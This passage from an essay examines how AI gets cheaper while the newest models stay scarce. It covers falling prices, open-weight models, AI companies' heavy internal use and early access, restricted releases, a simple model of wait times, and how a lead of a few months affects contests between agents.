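Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about 3-fold on another. Test scores also leave out much of the cost of real work, such as repeated attempts and a person to check the result, as readers of Roodman and Bye's article objected. Another reader pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investor subsidies may account for part of the fall in prices.

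Open-weight models also spread access. The best ones come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading commercial models. Those small enough for a home computer are further behind, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts their lag at a year or less on several measures. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever its maker later decides.

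However, running a free model still costs money. A small charity might have to rent computers and hire an engineer, while a commercial service would handle both. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, writes that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies are also making each level of performance cheaper. Users may not care which side wins, since the competition lowers prices either way.

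### The newest AI stays scarce

While the price of a given level of performance has been falling, the leading companies have been using far more AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the median researcher's use at $2,400 of computing a day, compared with about $600 in mid-August. Use therefore doubled twice, and Emberson found a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

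These figures are based on the AI's list prices. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but an outside organization would have to pay close to list price. At $2,400 a day, 250 working days would cost $600,000 per researcher. A university department could buy the same model, but it couldn't afford to let everyone use it that much.

Greater use of agents doesn't prove a proportionate advantage. Agents can waste computing power, and a researcher may run a hundred experiments just because they are easy to start. Mink, who writes for the newsletter The Rundown, argues that large budgets and early access to strong models may give AI companies an edge over others, but notes that the size of this edge is hard to measure.

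Early access is the other part of that edge. AI companies use some of their strongest models internally before releasing them, or don't release them at all. OpenAI researchers' spending rose steeply in late July 2026, and Willison (2026) guesses that they got the model later sold as GPT-6 Astra then. He was writing on September 6, after the model's release, so if he is right, they had it at most about six weeks before the public did.

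Sometimes a company chooses who can use a new model first. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, the model led a widely used ranking of AI models, but only selected cybersecurity experts could use it (Park, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It*). On November 10, Google opened it to developers, businesses and subscribers. The lowest subscription price was $100 a month in the United States, with daily limits on use in Google's search engine (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Google charged developers by the amount of text and set both its rates to double on December 1.

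The restriction lasted about two weeks and favored people based on occupation rather than wealth. Giving defenders a head start could protect weaker users, who can't fix the software they depend on. Park also cites a review describing Carbon as only slightly better than Google's previous model, so most people probably lost little by waiting.

A government can also remove a model from the market. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on July 1, so customers who had built their work around them had to find a substitute for almost three weeks, as Ukraine did when it lost access to American satellite images. Large customers can more easily keep contracts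 with several AI companies. An open-weight model offers small customers some protection, if they can run it and accept somewhat weaker performance.

### Why AI can be both cheap and scarce

The price estimates are for a fixed level of performance, while the best available level keeps rising. Suppose the newest AI always costs $100 for a certain job, and the price of each level of performance then falls to one-thirteenth every year.

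| | Price today | Price in one year | Price in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best AI | $100 | $7.70 | $0.59 |
| Next year's best AI | Not available | $100 | $7.70 |
| The best AI in two years | Not available | Not available | $100 |

Someone who can spend only $7.70 gets much better AI every year, but is always a year behind someone who can spend $100. In general, if the newest AI costs r times as much as a user can afford, the wait in years is:

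wait = log(r)/log(13)

A user with a tenth of the necessary money waits about 11 months for the price to fall far enough. The wait may be shorter, because Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at first, by about 66% a quarter. At that rate, the wait would be a little over six months. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

Lower prices do less to close the gap in quantity. If the price of an agent falls by half, a family that ran one can run two, and a bank that ran 1,000 can run 2,000. The ratio stays the same, but the absolute gap doubles. The supply of computing power also limits how many agents the world can run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes cheap models.

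For users who can pay $100 a month, the gap in quality seems fairly small and brief. The newest model reached them within about two weeks in Google's case and perhaps six in OpenAI's. The gap in how much AI they can use is much larger, since a subscription costs about $3 a day and OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth a day. People who rely on free or very cheap models face both gaps.

### When a lead of a few months matters

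A delay in getting better agents matters less when a task has a fixed standard than when it is a contest. Once a cheap agent can fill in a benefits form correctly, a better one adds little. In a contest, both sides may improve every year without any change in who wins.

Suppose the strength of the best agent doubles every year, and a weaker user is always six months behind. The table lists each side's strength and its contest share, which is its strength divided by the total.

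| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Weaker agent | 71 | 141 | 283 |
| Absolute gap | 29 | 59 | 117 |
| Stronger side's contest share | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Who can do a task that requires 150 | Neither | Only the stronger | Both |

The weaker user can soon do the fixed task too, but still loses 59% of contests. The delay also matters for a fixed task that no AI can do yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including the two strongest, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, so cheaper versions of those models would not meet it either.

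Many real negotiations limit how much the stronger side can take. A shopper with a weak agent can buy from another store, and in Zhu and colleagues' simulation the retail price gave buyers a reference point. A tenant who must renew a lease this week, or a supplier with only one large customer, has fewer alternatives and could lose much more to the other side's better agent. Cheap agents might help these people most by finding them another offer, even if the agents never bargain as well as the other side's.

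In some contests, a short lead can have lasting effects. An attacker who finds a software flaw two weeks before the defender can steal data that the defender cannot recover by improving its security later. If two companies race to patent the same drug, the second to finish gets no patent, even if its agents were only a month behind.

A short lead could also last if an AI company uses its unreleased model to build the next one faster, because it may then start each round ahead. The best argument against a permanent lead is that competitors have so far stayed close behind, and the makers of open-weight models have done so with less computing power. But they are catching up with the leading companies' released models, and may be further behind the unreleased ones.
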